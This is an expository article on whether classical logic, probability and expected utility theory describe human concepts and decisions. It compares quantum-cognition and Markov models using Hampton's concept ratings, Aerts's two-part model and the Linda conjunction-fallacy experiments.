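# Classical logic and probability as models of human concepts and decisions, and the consequences for AI

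## The classical rules, and the quantum rules proposed in their place

Classical logic and classical probability are the standard mathematics for combining concepts and judging how likely things are. In classical logic, a concept picks out a set of things, and the words "and", "or" and "not" stand for operations on sets. Classical probability assigns a number to each set. Expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice, weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Economists based their models of buyers and investors on these rules, psychologists used them as a first rough model of human reasoning, and computer scientists built them into artificial intelligence (AI).

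Since the 1950s economists, and later psychologists, have found people breaking the rules in regular ways. In the Linda problem, many people judge it more probable that a woman is a feminist and a bank teller than that she is a bank teller. In a 1997 Gallup poll, the share of people who called Bill Clinton and Al Gore honest depended on which man the interviewer asked about first. Psychologists disagree about the cause. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026) groups the explanations into three families: classical probability plus noise, separate rules of thumb for separate tasks, and quantum probability, which uses the arithmetic of quantum physics. Another classical explanation, which doesn't involve noise, is that answering a question changes a person's state of mind.

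### Sets and the probabilities of sets

Suppose a hundred jurors have heard the same case, and each has a definite view on whether the defendant is guilty and whether to punish the defendant. Busemeyer and Wang (2015), who favour quantum models, use these two questions to show where the classical and quantum rules differ. The made-up numbers below are the chances that a juror picked at random holds each pair of views.

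| | Punish | Do not punish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Not guilty | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Each event is a set of jurors. "Guilty and punish" is the intersection of two sets, the jurors who belong to both, and has probability 0.54. "Guilty or punish" is the union, the jurors who belong to at least one, and has probability 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.64. This sum uses additivity, the rule that when two sets have no members in common, the probability of belonging to one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. The other rules are that no probability is below zero and that the whole table sums to 1. A table with a probability for every combination of answers is called a joint distribution, and several results hold whenever one exists, whatever its numbers.

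The jurors who think the defendant guilty (0.60) divide into those who would punish (0.54) and those who would not (0.06). Since neither part can be negative, neither can exceed the total. In general, "A and B" is never more probable than A alone, which is called the conjunction rule.

The column for punishment divides in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* defines conditional probability as a ratio. Among jurors who think the defendant guilty, the probability of "punish" is 0.54 ÷ 0.60 = 0.9, and among the others it is 0.04 ÷ 0.40 = 0.1. Weighting each by the size of its group gives the total, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Under this rule, the law of total probability, the probability of A is the weighted average of its probability if X holds and its probability if X does not. The law is easy to test because a weighted average always lies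 between the two numbers that go into it. If 90 per cent of people punish when they believe in guilt and 10 per cent when they do not, the overall share who punish has to fall between 10 and 90 per cent, however many of them believe in guilt.

The order of the questions should not matter either. Starting with guilt, the probability of "guilty" and then "punish" is 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54. Starting with punishment, it is 0.58 × (0.54 ÷ 0.58), which is also 0.54, because the overlap of two sets is the same whichever set comes first. But the table describes what jurors think, while a poll records what they answer. The two will match in both orders only if answering one question does not change a juror's view on the other, and set theory does not guarantee that. The law of total probability needs the same assumption when an experimenter compares people who answered both questions with people who answered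 only one.

In the classical picture, concepts obey the same rules, applied to things instead of jurors. "Red fruit" is the overlap of the red things and the fruits. When people disagree about what belongs to a concept, psychologists use a membership weight, which is either the share of people who judge that an item belongs or the degree to which they judge it to belong. If 70 out of 100 people count a tomato as a fruit, at most 70 can consistently count it as a red fruit.

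### Expected utility and the sure-thing principle

A choice between uncertain prospects needs a second set of numbers, called utilities, for how much the person wants each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of probability times utility:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to illustrate where utilities come from. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Cardiff gets a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. If the person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions.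 The person can compare any two lotteries, and their preferences never run in a circle. However bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it could be worth taking. Finally, mixing the same third prize into two lotteries with the same probability does not change which one the person prefers, a condition called independence.

Real choices seldom come with known probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to cases where people must rely on their own beliefs. He proved that if a person's preferences obey his axioms, they determine both the probabilities the person acts on and, up to the choice of scale, the person's utilities.

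Savage motivated two of those axioms with a story quoted in Baccelli and Hartmann's *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2023). A businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the coming presidential election relevant. He concludes that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. So he buys without knowing who will win. This illustrates the sure-thing principle, which is that anyone who would prefer an option if they knew X was true, and would also prefer it if they knew X was false, should prefer it when X is unknown.

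The sure-thing principle follows from expected utility. The expected utility of buying is a weighted average of its value under each winner, and so is that of not buying. If buying is better under both winners, and the weights are the same for both options, buying has the higher average. The weights are the same because Savage's uncertain states are features of the world that the person cannot influence. If buying the property could swing the election, the argument would fail.

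Savage regarded the principle as a loose idea behind his formal axioms. One of those axioms, which most later writers call the sure-thing principle, applies when two options have the same result whenever X is false. The choice between them should then not depend on what that shared result is. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for someone with complete and transitive preferences, this axiom is equivalent to a version of the businessman's case-by-case reasoning, so a choice that violates one also violates the other.

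The best-known choices that break it come from an example the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, a hundred numbered tickets go into a draw.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Option 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Option 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Option 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer option 2 to option 1, and option 3 to option 4. No utilities can produce both preferences. Once the shared last column cancels, preferring option 2 to option 1 means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and preferring option 3 to option 4 means the reverse. Yet the choices do not look foolish, because choosing option 1 means giving up a certain $2,400 and getting nothing if ticket 1 is drawn, while neither option in the second pair guarantees any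 money.

One way to save the theory is to count the disappointment as part of the outcome, so that "nothing, after giving up a certain $2,400" is worse than plain nothing. The two pairs of options then no longer match, which removes the contradiction. But a theorist who can redescribe outcomes freely can make the theory fit almost any choice.

### What people should do and what they do

Allais's example bears on both the claim that people should follow the classical rules and the claim that they do, which writers on the subject often conflate. The encyclopedia's article presents expected utility as a standard for preferences, not a forecast of them. But Stefánsson writes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that neoclassical economists use the theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices. Experiments can refute the prediction without refuting the prescription, much as people's mistakes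 in addition don't show that arithmetic is wrong. They challenge the prescription only when people understand the rule, see that they have broken it and still stand by their choice, which is why Allais's example troubles philosophers as well as psychologists.

The case for following the classical rules rests largely on what happens to people who break them. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little money for A. They end up with what they started with, minus the money, and can repeat the same trades. "Dutch book" arguments make the same case for the rules of probability, with bets in place of trades. These arguments don't establish whether anyone has time to follow the rules. Pothos and Busemeyer (2022), in *Quantum Cognition*, point out that full classical inference is intractable for many real problems, so even a person who accepts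 every rule will have to take shortcuts.

### The classical rules in AI

Designers of AI systems mostly treated the rules as prescriptions, since a machine could be built to follow them. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored knowledge as if–then rules over classical categories and chained them together by logic. One such system was MYCIN, a Stanford program that suggested treatments for blood infections. Its builders attached rough "certainty factors" to its rules because a full joint distribution over symptoms and diseases seemed impractical. For twenty yes-or-no variables, a table of the joint distribution needs more than a million entries.

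Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, made the joint distribution practical to specify. A network is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Each variable has a table of its conditional probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows into it, and multiplying the matching entries gives the joint distribution. If none of the twenty variables has more than three parents, 160 numbers are enough. The conjunction rule and the law of total probability then hold automatically. Adding utilities to the probabilities gives an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility, and by the 1990s this had become the textbook definition of a rational machine.

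Aerts, Gabora and colleagues (2011), in *Quantum Structure in Cognition*, note that knowledge organisation systems, the catalogues and classification schemes behind search and storage, also represent concepts with classical structures. They argue that these systems therefore have the same trouble with human categories that classical sets do. Unlike a machine that only has to reason well, a machine that has to predict people, or infer what they want from their choices, needs a model of how they behave. Designers have often used the same classical rules for that model.

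### Quantum probability without the physics

Physicists developed the quantum probability rules in the early twentieth century because the classical ones failed for particles. In *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*, Huang, Epping and colleagues (2025) describe the psychological work as using those rules "without the physics". The claim is about which probability rules fit people's answers, and it does not require quantum events in the brain. In a 2018 draft with the same title, Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues assume that the brain is fully classical and that its ordinary neurons produce quantum-like patterns in judgement.

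Quantum probability represents events as subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents) instead of sets. It represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length one, called the state vector. In the simplest case, a yes-or-no question is a pair of axes at right angles, one for each answer. Dropping the arrow perpendicularly onto an answer's axis gives its projection, and the squared length of the projection is the probability of that answer. By Pythagoras's theorem, the two probabilities add up to 1. After the person answers, the arrow lies along the axis of that answer, again with length one.

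If two questions share the same axes, the order of asking makes no difference and classical probability applies. Two questions are incompatible if the axes of one are tilted against the axes of the other. An arrow that lies on an axis of the first question then lies between the axes of the second, so a person who is certain about one has to be uncertain about the other. Incompatible questions have no joint distribution.

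The arithmetic for the jurors' questions is easy if the axes for punishment are tilted by 45 degrees against those for guilt. Suppose one juror is certain of guilt, so the arrow lies along "guilty". If asked about guilt first, this juror says yes with probability 1. If asked about punishment first, the juror says "punish" or "do not punish" with probability 0.5 each, because the arrow is 45 degrees from both axes and the square of the cosine of 45 degrees is one half. Either answer moves the arrow onto an axis that is 45 degrees from "guilty", so the juror then says yes to the question of guilt with probability only 0.5.

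The lost half can be traced with coordinates. Measure the arrow by how far it runs along "guilty" and along "not guilty", so that the juror starts at (1, 0). The shadow on "punish" is (½, ½) and the shadow on "do not punish" is (½, −½). If nobody asks about punishment, the two shadows simply add up to the original arrow, and the part along "guilty" is ½ + ½ = 1, with a square of 1. If somebody does ask, the juror takes one route or the other, and the probabilities of the routes have to be squared first and added afterwards: ¼ + ¼ = ½. In general,

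P(B) = P(A, then B) + P(not A, then B) + interference,

where interference is the extra term by which a quantum probability departs from the law of total probability. It is +½ for "guilty" here. For "not guilty" it is −½, because there the coordinates ½ and −½ cancel when nobody asks.

This model also breaks the conjunction rule, if "and" means answering one question and then the other. The juror says "not guilty" with probability 0 when asked only about guilt, but says "punish" and then "not guilty" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

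A juror who starts with less certainty shows an order effect, in which the answers to two questions depend on which is asked first. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) works through a case with the same 45-degree tilt, and that case also applies to the jurors. Suppose the arrow's starting position gives "punish" a probability of 0.7 and "do not punish" 0.3. If the question about guilt comes first, the juror says "guilty" with probability 0.96 and then "do not punish" with probability 0.5, so the pair of answers has probability 0.48. If the question about punishment comes first, the same pair has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

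The usual argument that this geometry is plausible as psychology concerns questions that people have not settled in advance. Aerts and colleagues contrast two poll questions. Everyone asked "Are you a smoker?" already is or is not one, so the answer reports an existing fact. But some people asked about nuclear energy have no opinion yet and form one while answering. The arrow between two axes represents their state before they answer. Pothos and Busemeyer go further and treat quantum probability as a second standard of correct reasoning for questions that really are incompatible, not only as a description of error.

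### Static Bayesian models and Markov models

The nuclear-energy example shows that answering a question can change a person's mind. Much of the dispute over quantum models is about whether such changes follow quantum rules, which the example does not establish.

In a static Bayesian model, a person has a hidden state of mind that answering a question doesn't change. The answers may still be random, so a given state may produce "guilty" nine times in ten. The probability of a pair of answers is the product of their probabilities in each hidden state, averaged over the states, so the order of the questions makes no difference. Tull and Ozawa prove that every such model amounts to a single joint distribution. It therefore allows no order effects, interference or violations of the conjunction rule. When quantum theorists report that a finding rules out classical probability, the model it rules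 out is usually of this kind.

In a Markov model, a question can move a person from one hidden state of mind to another with a certain probability, and the resulting state determines the answer. The model is classical because its states form a set and the probabilities of separate states add up. Three states are enough to reproduce the answers of the juror who was certain of guilt: one for the start, one for having just said yes, and one for having just said no. A question about guilt leads to yes with probability 1 from the start, and with probability 0.5 after an answer about punishment. A question about punishment leads to yes with probability 0.5 from any state. These rules give the same probabilities as the tilted axes for both orders of the questions, without using an arrow.

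Tull and Ozawa prove that a Markov model exists for any data from sequences of questions, on the mild condition that the first answers do not depend on which questions will come later. Order effects and interference therefore rule out the static model but not classical probability. The law of total probability still holds within each sequence of questions, but the static model wrongly assumes that a single table can describe both people who answered one question and people who answered two.

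Some authors use "Markov model" in a narrower sense, which can cause confusion. The Markov model that Busemeyer and Wang compare with a quantum one obeys the law of total probability. In this model, a person reaches a definite opinion on the first question whether or not anyone asks it, so asking has no effect. Evidence against this model is therefore not evidence against the wider class of Markov models.

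Asking two yes-or-no questions in both orders yields six independent numbers, three for each order. The general three-state Markov model has six adjustable probabilities and can fit any such data, so a good fit is little evidence for it. The flat quantum model with the tilted axes has only two adjustable quantities, the direction of the arrow and the angle of the tilt, so data can easily contradict it. For example, it predicts that people who have just said yes to A will say yes to B exactly as often as people who have just said yes to B will say yes to A, because both probabilities depend on the same angle. Psychologists often use quantum models with more dimensions, which relax this constraint and have more adjustable quantities, and a theory of how answering changes a person's state of mind can add constraints to a Markov model. Because the constraints vary within both kinds of model,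 it is more useful to compare particular models by the results they rule out.

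## How people combine concepts such as "pet" and "fish"

If "pet fish" is the overlap of two sets, every animal has to be either a pet or not a pet. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people don't treat categories so strictly. They rank the members of a category by how good an example each one is, and they agree closely on the ranking. For instance, people rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is.

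These rankings measure typicality, which is different from membership. A penguin is an atypical bird, but nearly everyone agrees that it is a bird. Membership can also be unclear, as people disagree about whether an olive is a fruit, and some change their answer when asked again later.

### Fuzzy sets and the guppy

In 1965, the engineer Lotfi Zadeh published a set theory for categories with blurred boundaries. In a fuzzy set, each item belongs to some degree between 0 and 1. Under the usual rules, an item's degree of membership in "A and B" is the smaller of its degrees in A and B, its degree in "A or B" is the larger, and its degree in "not A" is 1 minus its degree in A.

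In 1981 the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised an objection now called the pet-fish problem. A guppy is a poor example of a pet, because people think first of dogs and cats, and a poor example of a fish, because they think first of trout or salmon. But it is an excellent example of a pet fish. If the guppy scores 0.4 as a pet and 0.5 as a fish, Zadeh's rule, which takes the lower of the two scores, gives it 0.4 as a pet fish. Under this rule, a guppy can never score higher as a pet fish than as a pet, whatever numbers are chosen.

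Osherson and Smith also objected to how the rule handles contradictions. Under this rule, a man who is tall to degree 0.5 is also "tall and not tall" to degree 0.5, whereas classical logic gives 0. However, Sozzo (2014), in *Conjunction and Negation of Natural Concepts*, cites experiments on such "borderline contradictions" in which some people accept that a borderline case both is and is not tall.

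The guppy is a problem for the fuzzy rule if the weights measure typicality, but it is not a problem for classical sets. A pet guppy can be a full member of both "pet" and "fish" and still be a better example of "pet fish" than of either. An experimenter testing the classical rules therefore has to ask about membership rather than typicality.

### Hampton's ratings

The psychologist James Hampton reported experiments in two 1988 papers in which participants rated items on a scale from −3 to +3. A positive number meant that the item belonged to the concept, a negative number meant that it didn't, and 0 meant that the participant could not decide. An item's membership weight is the number of positive ratings divided by the number of nonzero ratings. One experiment covered six pairs of concepts joined by "and", with 16 items for each pair. Another covered eight pairs joined by "or", with 24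 items for each pair.

Aerts and colleagues, who reprint the weights, prove that a classical model exists for an item exactly when three inequalities hold. If a and b are the item's weights for the two concepts and c is its weight for "A and B", then

c ≤ a,  c ≤ b,  and  a + b − c ≤ 1.

The first two inequalities are the conjunction rule. The third holds because the share of people who accept at least one of the concepts cannot exceed 1. For example, if 80 people in 100 call something a food and 70 call it a plant, at least 50 must call it both. Together, the inequalities limit c to a range that is often narrow.

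| Item | Weight for A | Weight for B | Classical range for "A and B" | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mint | food 0.872 | plant 0.806 | 0.677 to 0.806 | 0.897 |
| Cuckoo | bird 1 | pet 0.575 | 0.575 only | 0.842 |
| Chisel | weapon 0.400 | tool 0.975 | 0.375 to 0.400 | 0.641 |
| Cave | building 0.282 | dwelling 0.950 | 0.232 to 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Dishwasher | machine 1 | vehicle 0.025 | 0.025 only | 0 |

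Mint violates the first two inequalities, because 0.897 is greater than both 0.872 and 0.806. It satisfies the third, since 0.872 + 0.806 − 0.897 is about 0.78. *Quantum Structure in Cognition and the Foundations of Human Reasoning* (2014) concludes that no classical probability model exists for mint. The arithmetic is right, but the evidence is weak. The decimals correspond to 34 of 39 raters for "food", 29 of 36 for "plant" and 35 of 39 for "food and plant", so "food and plant" exceeds "food" by only one rater.

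The cuckoo is a much better case. Roughly a quarter of the raters must have accepted it as a "bird and pet" without accepting it as a pet. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because if the true share for "pet" were as high as 0.84, about four raters in ten would have had to answer wrongly by accident to lower the observed share to 0.575.

Aerts and colleagues classify 72 of the experiment's 96 items as overextended, meaning that the weight for "A and B" exceeds at least one of the weights for A and B separately. Another 3, including the dishwasher, violate only the third inequality, and they classify the remaining 21 as classical. All 16 items in the pair "furniture" and "household appliances" are overextended.

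Classically, an item's rating for "A or B" must be at least as high as its rating for each concept and no higher than the sum of the two. People's ratings break both limits. An ashtray scored 0.7 as a home furnishing and 0.3 as furniture, but only 0.25 as "home furnishings or furniture", which is below the minimum. A mushroom scored 0 as a fruit and 0.5 as a vegetable, but 0.9 as "fruits or vegetables", which is above the maximum. People who hesitate to call a mushroom a vegetable still seem willing to put it in the broader category.

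### Combining features instead of sets

The main psychological explanations treat a concept as a list of features, some more important than others. An item belongs to the concept if it matches the list well enough. When people combine two concepts, they build a new list and compare the item with that, so an item can match the new list without matching both of the old ones.

In 1988, Smith, Osherson and two colleagues proposed the selective modification model of how people combine concepts. The concept "apple" has attributes such as colour, shape and texture, and each attribute has "votes" spread over its possible values. Suppose colour has 25 votes for red and 5 for green. The phrase "green apple" moves all 30 votes to green and gives colour more weight when an object is compared with the concept, while the other attributes stay the same. A green apple then matches "green apple" better than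 it matches "apple". The model also predicts a larger gain when the adjective is unusual for the noun, so a brown apple should gain more from the phrase "brown apple" than a red one does from "red apple". Typicality ratings showed this pattern.

The model works best when the first word changes one attribute. "Pet" changes several attributes of "fish", including where it lives, how large it is and whether people intend to eat it. Hampton intended his own account, attribute inheritance, for such cases. The combined concept inherits features from both parent concepts, and each feature's importance is roughly the average of its importance in the two. The combined concept then keeps any feature that is essential to either parent, such as having gills, and drops any that is impossible for either, such as enjoying a walk. People may also add features that neither parent has, such as living in a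 glass bowl.

Because each feature's importance is averaged across the two concepts, a strong match with one can make up for a weak match with the other. A cuckoo has everything a bird needs, so people count it as a "bird and pet" even though it is a doubtful pet. The account therefore predicts that most overextended items will score between their weights for the two separate concepts, and most do. Only 5 of the 72 (mint, television, razor, tree house and ocean liner) score higher than both weights, and for some of these the excess comes from a single rater. Extra features such as the glass bowl could raise an item above both weights, as with the guppy's typicality.

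This explanation resembles representativeness, the idea that people judge likelihood by similarity, which psychologists use to explain the Linda problem. However, it seldom predicts an exact number. To predict 0.842 for the cuckoo, researchers would need a list of features, the importance of each and a threshold for membership. They can measure the first two separately by asking other people to list and rate features, so they can test the explanation even when its predictions are rough. Aerts and colleagues consider this insufficient and argue that no existing theory of concepts describes the effects satisfactorily.

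### Aerts's two-part model

The physicist Diederik Aerts proposed a quantum model in 2007. The two-slit experiment inspired the first version, according to *Quantum Structure in Cognition, Origins, Developments, Successes and Expectations* (2015). In that experiment, physicists fire particles at a barrier with two openings. When both are open, the measured chance of a particle hitting a given spot is the average of the chances with each opening alone, plus or minus an interference term. If each particle went through one opening or the other, the chance would equal the average.

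In this model the arrow stands for a concept, not for a person's state of mind as it did with the jurors, and each item is a yes-or-no question about the concept. Projecting the "food" arrow onto the "yes" subspace for mint gives the probability that someone counts mint as a food. Aerts places the arrows for the two concepts at right angles. He then adds them and shrinks the result back to length one, which gives a new arrow for the combined concept. Its membership weight is

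(a + b)/2 + interference.

The interference depends on an angle between the two arrows' phases, which has no effect on either concept alone. The interference can be positive or negative, but its size cannot exceed the smaller of √(ab) and √((1 − a)(1 − b)).

For mint, the average is 0.839 and the interference can range from -0.158 to 0.158. The observed weight of 0.897 requires interference of 0.059, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees. The model therefore fits mint, but with other angles it would also have fitted any weight from 0.68 to 0.997.

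The cave shows why averaging is not enough. Its average is 0.616 and its interference is at most 0.19, so the lowest possible weight is 0.43, well above the 0.282 that Hampton observed. Aerts therefore added a second, logical part, in which a person judges "building" and "dwelling" separately and says yes only if both answers are yes. In its simplest form, this part multiplies the two weights. The full formula is

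c = m²ab + n²[(a + b)/2 + interference],  with m² + n² = 1.

The two shares, m² and n², measure how much people reason logically and how much they treat the combination as a new concept. A logical share of 96 per cent gives the observed weight for the cave. For "or", the classical value for independent judgements, a + b − ab, replaces the product ab.

The model combines its averaging and logical parts in Fock space, a mathematical space that physicists use when the number of particles is not fixed. The averaging part corresponds to one particle and the logical part to two. Aerts (2007), in *General Quantum Modeling of Combining Concepts*, reported that a Fock-space model closely matched all of Hampton's results for "or".

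Such a match is weak evidence for the two-part formula. The formula takes a and b from the data, so for each item it has only one number left to fit and two quantities to adjust, an angle and a share. Aerts and colleagues choose the angle or the share afresh for each item. Nobody measures the angle independently, and the angle for mint can't be used to predict the result for peppercorn. For items with middling weights, the formula can fit almost any answer people might have given.

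The formula is more rigid at the extremes, where it cannot fit some of the data. Aerts and colleagues use the almond to illustrate reasoning with a new concept, because it scored 0.2 as a fruit and 0.1 as a vegetable but 0.425 as "fruits or vegetables". However, the averaging part can reach only 0.15 + 0.141 = 0.291, and the logical part gives 0.28, so no mixture of the two comes near 0.425. Small errors in the separate weights might explain the gap for the almond, but not for the mushroom, which scored 0.9 when the formula allows at most 0.5.

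Aerts and colleagues say only that the formula "usually" works for items that interference alone cannot fit, and they treat weights of exactly 0 or 1 as special cases. They also offer a different, eight-dimensional model that does include the almond and the mushroom. It is better in that it is more tightly constrained, representing each pair of concepts by the same subspaces for every item. But each item gets its own arrow with eight coordinates, seven of them free, to account for three weights.

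### Concepts with "not"

A fairer test would look for a pattern that the model implies for any choice of angles. Aerts, Sozzo and Veloz (2015), in *Quantum Structure of Negation and Conjunction in Human Thought*, came close to such a test by adding negated concepts. They asked 40 colleagues and friends to rate 24 items for each of four pairs of concepts: home furnishings and furniture, spices and herbs, pets and farmyard animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each pair, participants judged "A and B", then "A and not B", then "not A and B", and finally "not A and not B", along with the separate concepts.

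Classical probability requires the weights for these four combinations to add up to 1, like the four entries in the jurors' table. The quantity of interest, 1 minus that sum, should therefore be 0. The olive did not fit this rule. It scored 0.53 as a fruit, 0.63 as a vegetable, 0.47 as "not fruits" and 0.44 as "not vegetables".

| Combination | Observed weight | Average of the two separate weights |
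|---|---|---|
| Fruits and vegetables | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Fruits and not vegetables | 0.34 | 0.485 |
| Not fruits and vegetables | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Not fruits and not vegetables | 0.36 | 0.455 |
| Sum | 1.86 | 2.07 |

For the olive, the quantity is 1 − 1.86 = −0.86. Aerts and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of −0.97 to −0.64 across the items, which is too far from 0, and too regular, to be chance. They call the number's stability surprising and interpret it as a sign of a basic mechanism by which the mind forms concepts.

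Averaging can explain this number. If people simply average the weights of the two concepts, each separate weight counts for half in two of the four combinations, so the four averages add up to the sum of the four separate weights. The weights for a concept and its negation add up to about 1, so the total is about 2 and the quantity, which is 1 minus the total, is about −1 for any item. If the averaging part has a share of 80 per cent and the classical part 20 per cent, the quantity is about −0.8. This is a success for the two-part model, because its averaging part gives a value near −1 without any fitting of angles. But the success comes from the averaging, which Hampton's feature account also uses.

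Participants would produce the same number if some of them read "and" as "or". In everyday speech, "fruits and vegetables" usually means everything that is one or the other. The apple scored 1 as a fruit, 0.23 as a vegetable and 0.6 as "fruits and vegetables", about what one would expect if half the participants read the phrase that way. The classical weights for "A and B" and "A or B" always add up to a + b, so a group split evenly between the two readings gives exactly the average, (a + b)/2. Across the four combinations, the weights add up to 1 if everyone reads "and" strictly and to 3 if everyone reads it as "or". If 40 per cent of people read it as "or", the total is 1.8 and the quantity is −0.8, even though every participant follows classical logic.

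Misreading probably does not fully explain overextension. In a 1997 study, Hampton used phrases such as "tools which are also weapons", which hardly allow the loose reading, and still found overextension. The loose reading is also less natural for "home furnishings and not furniture". But experiments meant to measure how people combine concepts should use Hampton's wording.

Other details make the result less solid than Aerts and colleagues suggest. The quantity was −0.46 for the field mouse and −1.03 for the Doberman guard dog, so it is not constant. To show that it barely varies, they sorted the items by size and fitted a straight line with a slope of 0.004 per item, but over 96 items that adds up to almost 0.4. The participants also met the four combinations in a fixed order, so their earlier answers may have affected later ones. Sozzo's earlier paper reports matching figures for the first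 two combinations but gives 80 participants for the separate concepts and 40 for the combinations, while the later paper gives 40 throughout.

The full quantum model for these data has more freedom than the original. To fit four weights for the combinations of each item, it has four angles, four shares and a logical part that can match any classical joint distribution. The logical part can do this because it uses an "entangled" state, which lets the answers about A and B depend on each other. Aerts's group has also looked for entanglement with Bell tests on combined concepts. The parameters have to be consistent with each other, so a fit is not automatic, but Aerts and colleagues report one for almost all the items. A forecast for new items, with parameters fixed beforehand, would be more informative.

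### Whether the ratings are probabilities

Every argument from Hampton's inequalities depends on treating the membership weights as probabilities of fixed events. The weights have the form of probabilities, but the inequalities apply only if "pet" refers to the same set on its own as it does in "bird and pet".

There are good reasons to doubt that combined concepts violate classical probability. Aerts and colleagues point out that a stone lion is not a living being and that a kitchen island is not surrounded by water. Nobody takes these phrases as evidence against classical probability, since the words have changed their meaning. "Pet" may shift in a milder way. On its own it suggests an animal that lives in the house and answers to its name, while next to "bird" it may suggest any animal that somebody could keep in a cage. A cuckoo can then be a pet in the second sense but not the first,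 and the conjunction rule holds within each sense.

Aerts replies that his theory describes exactly this kind of change. In his theory, a concept has a state that changes with context, and quantum theory already provides mathematics for such states. A classical theorist can reply that sets can change with context too. Both sides must then explain how the change happens, because without an explanation either kind of mathematics can be adjusted to fit the ratings afterwards. Feature accounts have the advantage here because they connect the change to something people can report, such as what they expect of a pet bird.

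The weights also mix two kinds of uncertainty. A score of 0.575 for the cuckoo could mean that every rater was unsure, or that 23 people were certain it is a pet and 17 were certain it is not. Aerts's model treats every rater as undecided until asked, which suits the first case but not the second. Asking the same people again after a few weeks would help to distinguish the two cases, since settled opinions should change less often than answers made up on the spot.

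## The Linda problem and the conjunction fallacy

Hampton's participants judged whether items belonged to concepts, so their ratings may not have been probabilities. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked about probability directly. Their participants read a short sketch of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a degree in philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The participants then ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One statement was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and an active feminist.

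The conjunction rule implies that the longer statement cannot be more probable than the shorter one. Yet 89 per cent of undergraduates with no background in statistics ranked the longer statement as more probable. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for this mistake of judging "A and B" more probable than A or than B.

### The 1983 experiments

Tversky and Kahneman had expected people who saw both statements in the same list to notice that one included the other. When that didn't happen, they made the comparison steadily more obvious.

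| Task | Participants | Share committing the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements | 88 undergraduates without statistics | 89% |
| Rank eight statements | 53 graduate and medical students with some statistics | 90% |
| Rank eight statements | 32 doctoral students in decision science | 85% |
| Pick the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate both statements from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
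| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Pick one of the two to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate both statements from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Training in statistics made no difference when people rated the two statements along with six others, but it more than halved the error rate when they rated only the two. The trained students apparently shared the usual intuition about Linda but overruled it when they saw that the rule applied. Undergraduates often didn't overrule it even when they were shown the rule. In one test, 58 of them read two opposing arguments, one that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and the other that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The second argument was more convincing to 65 per cent of them.

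Experts also committed the fallacy in their own fields. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. For a woman with a blood clot in the lung, the list included partial paralysis, an unusual symptom of the condition, and partial paralysis with shortness of breath, a typical one. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91 per cent ranked the pair above the unusual symptom alone. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of professionals put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year at 0.14 per cent. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same break at 0.47 per cent.

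Tversky and Kahneman wrote the problems to provoke the mistake, so these rates do not show how often people make it in everyday life. When they replaced the sketch with "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. Paying people for correct answers and letting them discuss the problem may also reduce the mistake. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) reran the Linda problem with small payments for correct answers and found significantly fewer violations than in 1983. According to the abstract of *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, an earlier version of the same study, the rate fell dramatically when participants could talk the problem over, especially in groups of three. Charness, Karni and Levin doubt that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions.

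### What participants take the words to mean

Some critics argue that the participants made no mistake, because they answered a different question from the one the experimenters had in mind. If a café offers "coffee" and "coffee with milk", customers assume that the first comes without milk. Likewise, "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist, an unstated meaning that linguists call an implicature. On that reading, Linda could well be more likely to be a bank teller who is a feminist than one who is not.

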